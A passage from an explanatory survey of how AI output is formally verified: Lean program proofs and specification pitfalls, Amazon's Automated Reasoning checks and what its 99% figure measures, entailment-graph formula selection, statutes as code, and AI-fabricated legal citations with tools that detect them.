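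Testing the specification on examples works better. It should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, so MaxCorrect fails if it accepts 0 for that list, and the sorting specification fails if it accepts the empty list. Serbanuta and colleagues restated 1,007 specifications from the Verus originals and could validate 658 of them this way. For the other 349, the benchmark had no suitable tests or the tests could not finish, so an AI agent compared the specifications with the originals, checking only a sample in some groups. It found no wrong or weakened specifications among those it checked.

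That part of the evidence is weaker because an AI judge can miss errors. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged specifications it had written from English descriptions, and it approved 49 of the 191 (about 26%) that test cases had shown to be wrong. Comparing two formal specifications is probably easier than comparing one with an English text, but nobody has measured how much easier in this case.

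Researchers can go further and try to prove that a new specification is equivalent to a trusted one. *VerusEval* (2026) proved equivalence for fewer than half of the model-written specifications that had passed the verifier. Some of the rest may be correct, since a failed proof attempt doesn't show that two specifications differ. The method is mainly useful for evaluating models, because a developer who already has a trusted specification has little need for another.

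Preconditions can be defective too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that translated into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model had made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In the same way, a precondition that no input can meet makes any claim about a program's output provable. Finding one input that meets the precondition rules this out.

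### What a program proof leaves out

One bug affecting lean-zip was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. A malicious file could set n to 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. The sum then wrapped round to 23, so the program could write far more data than the reserved space could hold. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. The reader used a size given in the file without checking it, and crashed when it ran out of memory.

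Compilers pose a similar risk, as they do for the Lean kernel con-leche. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) avoids this risk by proving properties of the finished machine code. Anthropic's proofs also cover compiled code, but for RISC-V processors. A server or phone with a different type of processor runs different machine code, so those proofs do not automatically apply to it. Proofs of machine code also rely on a mathematical model of the processor, and a real chip can have faults that the model does not include.

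Most such proofs also don't cover running time. Lean-zip's theorem would hold however long decompression took. In a brake controller, a correct answer that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one, and in encryption software, small differences in running time can reveal a secret key. A proof can cover timing only if the specification includes it and someone has modelled how long the hardware takes.

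A proof also has to assume that the outside libraries a program calls behave as described, and that any translation between the program and the proof is accurate. Tolmach and Klaus warn that when a language model rewrites a program in a formal language, it can leave out an error-handling path, and no proof about the rewritten version will reveal this. They cite SysMoBench, a test in which Claude had to model Etcd, a database that uses a published protocol to keep several copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the protocol's original paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored near 100% for syntax and about 46% for conformance to the code.

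Serbanuta and colleagues reduced this risk by using a conventional program to translate Rust into Lean. They ran 19,555 test cases on the translated programs, and every output matched that of the original Rust program. These tests do not prove the translator correct, but developers who find an error can fix the faulty rule for every program at once.

### The debate over what these proofs establish

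In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that Opus 5.5, given a couple of short prompts, had formalised a software kit for building AI agents and proposed 16 bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, write that some readers concluded that verification now took only a prompt, while others replied that nobody knew what the proofs verified.

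Optimists argue that nobody needs to trust or even read the proof. Langley points out that once a statement is correct, in principle it only matters that a proof exists, which makes language models ideal for producing proofs. In Lorica's interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), de Moura makes a similar case for Lean, citing its kernel and external checkers.

Critics mostly accept this but object to what people infer from it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but is not reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things. Tolmach and Klaus think the difficulty has moved from finding proofs to choosing what to prove and modelling the program faithfully.

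The critics are right about what "verified" should mean, but their objections do not apply to bug-finding. A bug that a developer can reproduce is real even if the formal model that exposed it was inaccurate. A claim that software is correct, however, requires that someone has read the theorem and that the formal model is dependably linked to the code that runs. The seL4 proof met both conditions before language models could help, and a language model's proof establishes just as much if it meets them too.

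How much work this saves depends on the length of the specification. For the digit-reversing function, the specification is about as long as the code and follows the same method, so reading it takes nearly as much effort as reading the code, and the same misunderstanding could easily affect both. The lean-zip theorem fits on one line and constrains an entire compression program. Lorica suggests similar properties for payment systems, for example that money cannot disappear during a transfer. A bank's staff could read and agree on that property, then let agents rewrite the code that must satisfy it as often as they liked.

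## Company rules: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Companies already have written rules for much of what their chatbots need to get right, such as who qualifies for a refund, a mortgage or parental leave. But the rules are in English, and a solver can't use them until they are translated into logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that uses language models to do most of this translation. It is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for language-model applications.

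In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised that the checks would give "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. AWS announced the general release in August 2025 with *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The most detailed public account of the design and its performance is *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by AWS's own researchers An, Bayless and colleagues.

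### From a policy document to logical rules

The customer uploads a policy document, and the service turns it into rules in three stages.

1. Software splits the document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can express formally, and writes them as variables and rules for an SMT solver. If a rule is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again.
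2. The software merges the results. Two passages may have produced different variables for the same thing, so it compares the variables' meanings and unifies those that match.
3. People vet the rules and correct them.

A sentence such as "the low-season fee is 75% of the regular fee" becomes

if isLowSeason, then admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee.

Each variable keeps a description in English, which language models later use to match a chatbot's words to the right variable.

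The third stage is optional and takes a lot of work for a long document. For example, An and colleagues got 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document. To help reviewers, the service includes a program that looks for unused variables and contradictory rules. It also shows the rules in English for reviewers who don't read logic, using fixed templates because a language model's paraphrase might hide an error. The solver can also generate scenarios that the rules allow, and a reviewer says whether each one should be possible. These scenarios start out in logic, so a surprising one means that the rules are wrong, not that a model mistranslated the test.

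AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* also describes a report that links every rule to the sentences it came from and scores how well the rules cover the document. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced tools that automate some of the repairs. It also says that the quality of the results depends on how well a policy is defined.

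### From an answer to a verdict

When a chatbot answers a question, several language models (three in the tests below) each translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. For example, in "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50, and the conclusion is that the visitor can enter.

The solver then compares the translations. Two formulas can look different but mean the same thing, so it tests whether each translation implies the statement "if the premises hold, so does the conclusion". The confidence score is the share of translations that do. If two models translate the answer as "entry is allowed" and the third as "entry is not allowed", the first reading scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default, the service abstains unless all three agree.

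Finally, the solver tests the agreed translation against the rules and returns one of these findings.

| Finding | What it means |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the conclusion |
| Invalid | The rules and premises imply that the conclusion is false |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion is consistent with the rules and premises but does not follow from them |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other |
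| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree too much |
| No translations | The models could not express the text with the policy's variables |
| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds the service's limits |

The solver has to look for impossible premises first, because any conclusion follows from them.

AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends serving valid answers, rewriting invalid ones, and asking the user for clarification when the finding is "satisfiable" or "translation ambiguous". The service never blocks an answer, so the customer's software has to act on the findings. If a developer forgets to tag the text for checking, some of Amazon's interfaces skip the check without an error message.

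A finding of "valid" covers only the parts of the answer that the policy's variables capture. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might return "valid" for this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

### The senior with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the process with a park that has these rules:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
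- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final fee with credits. A credit is worth $1, costs $0.60 and comes in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says that this is not enough. The calculation depends on whether the visitor buys credits.

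| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| After the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash needed | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Price of the credits | $0 | $9.00 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits, but can get in with 15 credits and have 6 cents left. No other number of credits works, because ten would bring the total to $37.54 and twenty would exceed half of the fee.

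The service returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the visitor buys three packs and gets in, and another in which they buy none and do not get in. This label understates the problem, because a flat "no" is right only if every way of paying fails, and the solver had found one that works. But the rules leave the number of credits open, so the solver could neither prove nor refute the chatbot's answer. The chatbot can use the scenarios to correct its answer.

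Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, approved the chatbot's answer. Both correctly worked out the price without credits, then dismissed credits because using them shrinks the discount. Neither calculated that 15 credits save $6, which is more than the $5.625 that using credits adds to the fee. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better on a puzzle this small. The example still shows an advantage of the solver, which covers every way of paying that the rules allow.

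### What the 99% measures

An and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA-logic, a set of 563 questions and answers about policy documents. The answer was right in 377 cases. The researchers made most of the other 186 by altering right answers, for example by removing a condition or changing "yes" to "no". Language models translated the policies into rules, which nobody vetted. Running each case three times gave 1,689 decisions. The results below are for the strictest setting, which requires all three translations to agree.

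| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 169 | 962 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 548 |

The researchers define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals:

1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4%.

This measure is weaker than strict soundness and easy to score well on. A checker that rejected everything would score 100%, and one that approved everything would still score 67% on this dataset.

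The service approved ten of the 558 wrong answers, or 1.8%. Those ten made up 5.6% of its 179 approvals, so its precision was 94.4%. Its recall, the share of right answers it approved, was only 14.9%. If every refusal to approve a right answer counts as a mistake, 42.4% of its decisions were correct, which is what "accuracy" normally means.

AWS does not specify in its advertising which measure of accuracy it uses. The 2025 announcement uses the term "verification accuracy". *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses", which is harder to defend because the service detected about one in seven correct responses in the researchers' own test.

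An and colleagues say they chose their measure partly because their customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. Safety-critical industries also often state reliability as a number of nines. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report recall. They do not consider a refusal to approve a failure, because the chatbot can revise the answer or pass the question to a person.

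This makes sense for the company that runs the chatbot. If it handled 10,000 requests a day with the same mix of right and wrong answers, it could expect about 59 wrong approvals a day. A customer who has received an approved answer is more interested in the chance that it is wrong, which was 1 in 18 in the test. But that figure is partly due to the test's mix of answers, a third of which were wrong. If a chatbot gave right answers 95% of the time, and the service's approval rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same as in the test, only about 1 approval in 160 would be wrong. The service would still refuse to approve 85% of the right answers.

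These percentages are also based on only ten errors, which could come from as few as four of the 186 wrong answers because the researchers ran each case three times. They add that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make in practice.

### What happens to the answers it does not approve

The value of the service depends heavily on what happens to answers it does not find valid. An and colleagues had a language model revise these answers using the solver's explanations. On human-vetted policies from six businesses, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Revision worked best on invalid answers, 83% of which became valid within five rounds. Only a quarter of answers with ambiguous translations became valid, because the problem was often in the policy's variables rather than the answer.

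The service made these judgements itself, so some of the new approvals may be wrong. Retrying gives a checker more chances to make a mistake, as the earlier calculation with 20 attempts showed. The best evidence comes from 14 questions that human annotators judged unanswerable from the source documents. After up to ten rounds of revision, Amazon's service had approved an answer to one of them. Under the same procedure, a panel of three AI judges had approved answers to nine, and three other judging methods had approved answers to all 14. This suggests that retrying leads to far fewer wrong approvals with the service than with AI judges, though 14 questions are too few for a useful estimate of the difference.

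### Comparison with AI judges

The researchers ran other checkers on the same 1,689 decisions. SelfCheckGPT, in the last row, compares an answer with other answers that a model generates.

| Checker | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Amazon's soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
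| Three AI judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |

Another solver-based method, LINC, scored 99.9% for soundness. But it approved only 76 answers and failed to formalise 696 of the 1,689 cases.

Approvals from Amazon's service were correct only slightly more often than those from a good AI judge. Most of the service's lead in soundness came from approving fewer answers. With a single translation, the solver did about as well as the panel of AI judges, so most of the advantage on this test came from having three models translate each answer. That redundancy prevented 17 wrong approvals, but also 148 right ones.

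Which checker is better depends on how much harm an error does. Compared with the strictest Amazon setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking gave 453 more right approvals and 39 more wrong ones. The extra right approvals outweigh the extra wrong ones if a wrong approval does less harm than about 12 right approvals do good. The harm is probably greater than that for a wrongly promised loan, but probably less for most questions about park tickets. Newer models would change the figures for both checkers, since a better model can both judge and translate better.

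The service also takes longer than an ordinary filter, at 5 to 15 seconds per answer, but it shows the customer the rules that led to each verdict. An auditor can check that reasoning with a separate theorem prover, which isn't possible with an AI judge's explanation. In the park example, the judge's explanation was wrong.

### What people add by vetting the rules

In a smaller study, An and colleagues compared two sets of rules for the airline Ryanair's refund policy. One came straight from the language models, and a person had spent several hours correcting the other. On 62 test cases, the corrections reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20, out of a possible 44.

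One of the problems came from an exception. The policy says near the start that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later section lists circumstances in which they do, such as being denied boarding. The language model turned these into two separate rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, there is a refund.

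A passenger who is denied boarding on a flight that operates falls under both rules, so the rules contradict each other. The chatbot correctly said that such a passenger was eligible, but the service returned "impossible". Anyone reading the two rules can see at once that the first needs an exception.

Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but does not make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can also claim one. The airline has to decide what it meant, so no translator can resolve the ambiguity.

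The perfect score after vetting is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test contained only 18 wrong answers. Approving none of them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an actual error rate on such answers as high as 15%. Also, only about a third of the tests were held out during vetting.

### Wrong translations that give the right verdict

Customers can test their rules by checking that known questions get the expected verdicts, but a wrong translation of the policy can pass this test. For example, if a model writes "less than" where the policy has "more than", the solver may return "satisfiable" for both versions.

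In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied 950 translations, 260 of which were wrong but gave the same verdict as a reference translation. They scored each method of spotting the wrong ones by how often it ranked a correct translation above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The solver's verdict also scored 0.5, because the verdicts were the same. A vote among five translations, which is similar to Amazon's redundancy, scored 0.863. A language model they trained for the task scored 0.961.

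Comparing translations therefore catches many errors, but it fails when the models share a misreading, which is common among AI judges. The trained model has a different weakness, because its training labels came from comparisons with the reference translations. Singh and colleagues asked a panel of language models what the English meant in a set of disputed cases. The trained model scored lower at predicting the panel's majority view (0.679) than an ordinary AI judge (0.778).

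Relying on the verdict is a particular problem with the checker for financial rules that Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) describe in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*. Its design resembles Amazon's, with a language model that translates the law and the facts of a case for a solver. They tested it on 87 enforcement cases from Taiwan's financial regulator. In one of these, an insurer's capital was 111% of its risk-based capital. The law requires insurers between 50% and 150% to carry out an improvement plan, among other things, and this insurer had submitted a plan but not carried it out. The solver finds that the law, the facts and the assumption that no penalty is due cannot all be true, so a penalty follows. The system can then look for the smallest change in the facts that would have made the insurer compliant.

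Hsia and colleagues report that 86.2% of the generated solver code was correct. But if the solver does not find a violation, the system rewrites its formulas until the solver finds one, so a wrong formula can pass this test by yielding a violation. Every case came from the regulator's enforcement records, so the results also provide little evidence of how often the system would flag a company that had followed the rules. To measure that, the researchers would need cases in which the regulator had investigated and found no violation.

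### Entailment graphs

When several translations disagree, a majority vote ignores how they differ. One formula is stronger than another if it implies the other but not the reverse, so it rules out more. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), also from AWS, uses relative strength to choose among candidate translations of rules that software enforces on cloud systems before they go live. For that purpose, a formula that is too strong causes inconvenience, while one that is too weak lets violations through.

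The risk is reversed when a solver uses a rule as a premise, as Amazon's guardrail does. A rule that is too strong then lets the solver prove claims it should not, which leads to false approvals. Acar and Goldweber's method can search in either direction, but in their tests they selected formulas only for enforcement.

Their main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A language model might propose four readings, each of which says what every request must have:

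- A: a client certificate and a signed token that authorises payments
- B: a client certificate and an approved network address
- C: a client certificate
- D: any valid credential

A solver finds that formulas A and B each imply C, and that C implies D. These implications form an entailment graph, with arrows from stronger to weaker formulas. The search starts with the strongest candidates and moves to weaker ones as long as they are still strong enough.

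Suppose the service handles card payments on an open network, and an industry standard requires proof of authorisation for each payment. B is ruled out because no list of approved addresses could cover all the legitimate customers. A is strong enough. To decide whether C is too, the program asks a language model only about the difference between them, which is whether the system still satisfies the rule if every request has a certificate but some lack a token. Under the card standard it does not, so the search stops at A. On a trusted internal network with no such standard, it would, and the search could continue to D.

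Asking only about the difference loses nothing. Let u be a formula that is strong enough and v a weaker one. Any situation that v allows is either one that u also allows, which is already known to be acceptable, or one that satisfies

v and not u.

So v is strong enough exactly when all of these extra situations are acceptable.

If the language model wrongly answers no, the search stops early and the chosen formula is stricter than necessary, but still safe. Acar and Goldweber proved, and checked in Lean, that the chosen formula is always safe if every yes is correct, no matter how poor the candidates are. The proof cannot establish that a language model's answers about an English sentence are correct, so the guarantee depends on an assumption much like the one behind an AI judge. The questions are narrower, though, and only a wrong yes can make the formula unsafe.

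### How well the graphs worked

Acar and Goldweber took 64 rules for AWS systems and generated ten candidate formulas for each. For 44 rules, the candidates were all equivalent, so no choice was needed. For the other 20, an expert deployed compliant and non-compliant systems to see what each rule actually allowed, then reviewed the choice of formula.

| Method | Same as the expert's choice | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | No choice |
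|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Most common formula | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language model picks the most consistent | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Language model judges each formula separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The simpler selection methods in the second and third rows were unsafe in 25% and 10% of cases. In one case, a rule required all methods in a web gateway to have logging enabled. Four of the ten candidates meant "if there are any methods, they all have logging", and three meant "there is at least one method, and all have logging". A majority vote picks the first reading, which approves a gateway with no methods. The graph search chose the second reading, which matches AWS's treatment of such a gateway as a violation.

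In the last row of the table, the same language model was used without the graph and was asked whether each formula as a whole was strong enough. It made five unsafe choices, and for six rules it rejected every candidate, including the correct one. So most of the improvement came from asking about small differences.

Finding no failures in 20 cases is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and a larger study did find failures. It covered 152 more statements, many of them altered versions of the original rules. A language model flagged 13 selections as suspect, and the researchers checked those by hand. In three, the model answering the questions had wrongly said yes. For example, one rule required an encryption setting to be "ENABLED", but the model also accepted "enabled" in lower case, which does not turn encryption on.

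In the other ten, none of the candidates was strong enough. The search should then have reported no answer, but the program returned a formula that was too weak. The proof covers a search that checks its starting points, and the program skipped that step. At most 139 of the 152 selections were safe (91.4%), or at most 149 (98.0%) if these ten are counted as abstentions. Nobody inspected the selections that the language model had not flagged, so there may be more failures.

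Acar and Goldweber also tried to measure how often the model was correct when it answered yes. In the 20-case study it answered yes 30 times. The solver confirmed 22 of these answers, refuted one, and could not settle the other seven because they depended on facts that nobody had formalised. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposed the formulas, answered the questions and carried out the later audit, so a misunderstanding could have gone unnoticed through all three stages.

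Strictness can also inflate these scores. Joining all the candidates with "and" passed the larger study's automatic test of strength in all 152 cases, much as a checker that rejects everything gets a perfect score on Amazon's measure. The 18 exact matches in the smaller study are better evidence because strictness alone cannot produce them.

### Policies without a solver's verdict

A system can use rules written in logic without a solver checking its answers against them. For *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) used Amazon's service to formalise accounting and securities rules, then put those rules into the instructions of a financial assistant. The assistant answered 94.7% of questions about company finances correctly, and the rules accounted for 4.3 percentage points of that. The V in the system's name stands for "Verified", but no solver checks its answers, so the 94.7% is an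 ordinary test score.

Many company policies don't suit a solver. For example, whether a chatbot should have handed a long conversation over to a person may depend on what the customer meant and how often they repeated it. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, turn such policies into ordinary programs that send narrow questions to small language models and combine the answers in code. During development, other models search for cases in which the program and the policy conflict, and a stronger model that has read the whole policy decides which is right. The finished programs had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, and their verdicts varied much less from run to run than those of large reasoning models. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that this approach gives up formal guarantees to cover policies that solvers can't handle. Although the code always combines the answers in the same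 way, the small models can still answer any of the questions incorrectly.

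## Law: statutes turned into logic and citations in court filings

A tax office has to apply a statute as the legislature passed it, whereas an airline can rewrite an ambiguous refund policy. Code that implements a statute must therefore follow the text closely, and many tax and benefit rules are precise enough to make this possible. Court filings are harder to check because they argue from earlier cases, and a program can confirm that a case exists far more reliably than it can confirm that the case supports the argument.

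### Writing a statute as code

Statutes often give a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. A programmer or a model that translates each sentence separately can produce contradictory rules, as happened with the Ryanair policy. *Catala* (2021) introduced a programming language of the same name that avoids this problem. Each paragraph of the law appears beside the code that translates it, and the language uses prioritised default logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception overrides it.

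US tax law on selling a home has this structure. The general rule lets a seller exclude up to $250,000 of the profit on their main home from taxable income. An exception raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file a joint return and meet certain conditions. A Catala program finds the limit for a particular seller as follows:

1. It checks whether any exception applies. If exactly one does, the program uses the limit from that exception.
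2. If none applies, it uses the general rule.
3. If two exceptions apply and the code does not rank them, it reports a conflict instead of choosing one.

On a profit of $300,000, a single seller would owe tax on $50,000 and a qualifying couple would owe nothing. If the legislature later adds an exception, a programmer can add code beside the new paragraph without changing the general rule. The code therefore keeps the structure of the law, so a lawyer can compare the two one paragraph at a time. The language's designers used it to express complex sections of the US tax code and the calculation of French family benefits.

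Such a program can serve as the specification for a chatbot's answer, since a checker can run it on the same facts and compare the amounts. The program cannot establish the facts themselves, such as whether the house was the seller's main home.

### Translating a rule there and back

Comparing code with the law by hand takes a lot of time. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a way to automate part of the comparison when a language model writes the translation:

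1. The model translates a provision into a formula.
2. A fresh session, which sees the formula but not the law, translates it back into English.
3. Another fresh session translates that English into a second formula.
4. An SMT solver looks for a situation in which the two formulas disagree. If none exists, they are equivalent.

All the formulas use a fixed vocabulary of legal concepts, so the solver can compare them. If they differ, a model looks for the first step that went wrong. The system then repairs that step and redoes any later ones, for up to three rounds.

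Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. The table shows how often the two formulas were equivalent.

| Rules | Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 77.9% |

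GPT-5.2 was bad at finding the faulty step and nearly always picked the first one. When Claude was used only to find the faulty step, GPT-5.2's results after repair rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

The translations of the law may have improved by less than the increases. Only a repair to the first step changes the first formula, which is the one somebody would use. On the traffic rules, Claude blamed a later step about three-quarters of the time. If it was right, those repairs removed false alarms without changing the translation of the law.

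Both formulas can be wrong even when they agree. Suppose a rule requires drivers to signal for at least the last 100 feet before a turn, and the first translation leaves out the distance. The English version made from that formula then requires only a signal before the turn. In a round trip, the second formula is translated from this English version rather than the original rule, so it matches the first and the solver finds no difference. Amazon's service has several models translate the original text, so one model may keep a condition that another drops.

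To estimate how often this happens, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. Across all the repair methods they tried, the model classified the pair as unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 28% of those whose formulas differed. Agreement is therefore fairly weak evidence of a faithful translation. The small model also makes mistakes on legal text, so 16% is not a reliable error rate. Measuring the true rate would require people to compare the formulas with the law, which the researchers considered impractical at this scale.

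Exceptions were also a problem in some of the rules that the system could not repair. The English version restated an exception as a positive rule, and the second formula then reversed its meaning. The system also translates each provision separately, although statutes often rely on definitions in other sections.

### What "reasonable" means

Some rules cannot be translated exactly into logic, however good the translator is. The Texas Transportation Code forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the circumstances then existing". A model could write this as a formula with a term for "reasonable and prudent speed", and the round trip would probably succeed because the same undefined term would appear in both formulas. But the solver could not determine whether 50 miles an hour was too fast on a wet road at night.

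Texas requires drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. Replacing that requirement with the posted speed limit would change the law, because exceeding the limit is only initial evidence that a speed was unreasonable, and a driver below the limit can still be going too fast on ice. Legislators use words like "reasonable" because they cannot list every circumstance in advance, and courts then decide case by case what the words require.

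### Invented cases

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief containing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since built a database of similar cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The database mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The total therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and includes cases that ended with only a warning. In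 October, Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which the database marked 116 as leading to a professional sanction. Another 885 involved people representing themselves.

The quarterly figures fell in 2026 from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better models and tools, but the recent figures may rise as more decisions come to light. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, were less optimistic. They had eight versions of free ChatGPT draft legal documents, then checked more than 8,000 of the citations. About 25% were fake in the earliest versions, 1.23% in the best version from mid-2024 and 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these results do not contradict Charlotin's explanation for the fall in 2026.

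Lawyers can also buy research tools that search a legal database before answering. In the best-known test of these tools, published in 2025 by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, error rates ranged from 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Stanford team counted any answer that was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so most of these errors were probably not invented cases. The tested tools date from 2024, and later evidence shows that errors remain but doesn't give a comparable rate. In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeal, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool from the legal publisher behind Westlaw, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that in a test by the legal AI company Harvey, even the strongest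 models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside.

### Does the case exist?

A US citation such as "995 F.2d 348" gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page. A program can look this up in a database and compare the name of the case it finds with the name in the filing. It needs to do both, because an invented name can come with a real reference. Liu and colleagues give an example in which "995 F.2d 348" followed the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. The page belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

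Software with complete records can tell with near certainty whether a cited case exists. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free lookup tool that developers can use to check every citation in a brief against a database of more than 18 million. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built an AI agent that searches legal databases and the web, and tested it on excerpts from real briefs into which they had inserted errors. Their paper, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, reports early results in which the agent, running on GPT-5, caught every non-existent citation and 97.1% of mismatched names.

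However, the checker relies on the database being complete and accurate. If a real case is missing, the checker raises a false alarm. This is a particular problem for free databases because many opinions are available only by subscription. A false entry is worse because the checker can then accept an invented case. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented opinions to his decision as a warning, and both major commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, initially loaded its full text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. They corrected this within a few days.

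### Is the quotation accurate?

An ordinary program can check a quotation without a language model by comparing it with the text of the opinion, as long as the program allows for conventions such as brackets and ellipses. Liu and colleagues created misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, for example "falls within" with "resides within". Their GPT-5 agent caught 95.2% of these. A direct comparison with a complete and accurate text would catch them all.

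Page numbers are harder to check because free databases often omit the official ones. The agent caught only 52.8% of wrong page references.

An argument can pass this check and still be unsound. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking the citations, then filed a correction. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Similarly, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them. The Oregon court called this a cover-up, and the penalties and fees came to about $110,000. In both cases, a simple citation checker would have flagged less in the edited text, even though the false law remained.

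### Does the case support the point?

According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), an appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. To judge whether a real case supports a point, a checker has to understand both the opinion and the argument, because two passages can discuss the same legal doctrine in similar words and support different conclusions.

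*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested how well language models judge whether a cited text supports the point it is cited for. Each model received a passage from a legal document and the text it cited. Verma took the citations from real documents and replaced some of them with an unrelated case, another case cited nearby, or a different page of the same case. The table shows how many altered citations selected models caught in court opinions, and how many valid ones they wrongly flagged.

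| Model | Unrelated case | Nearby case | Wrong page | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
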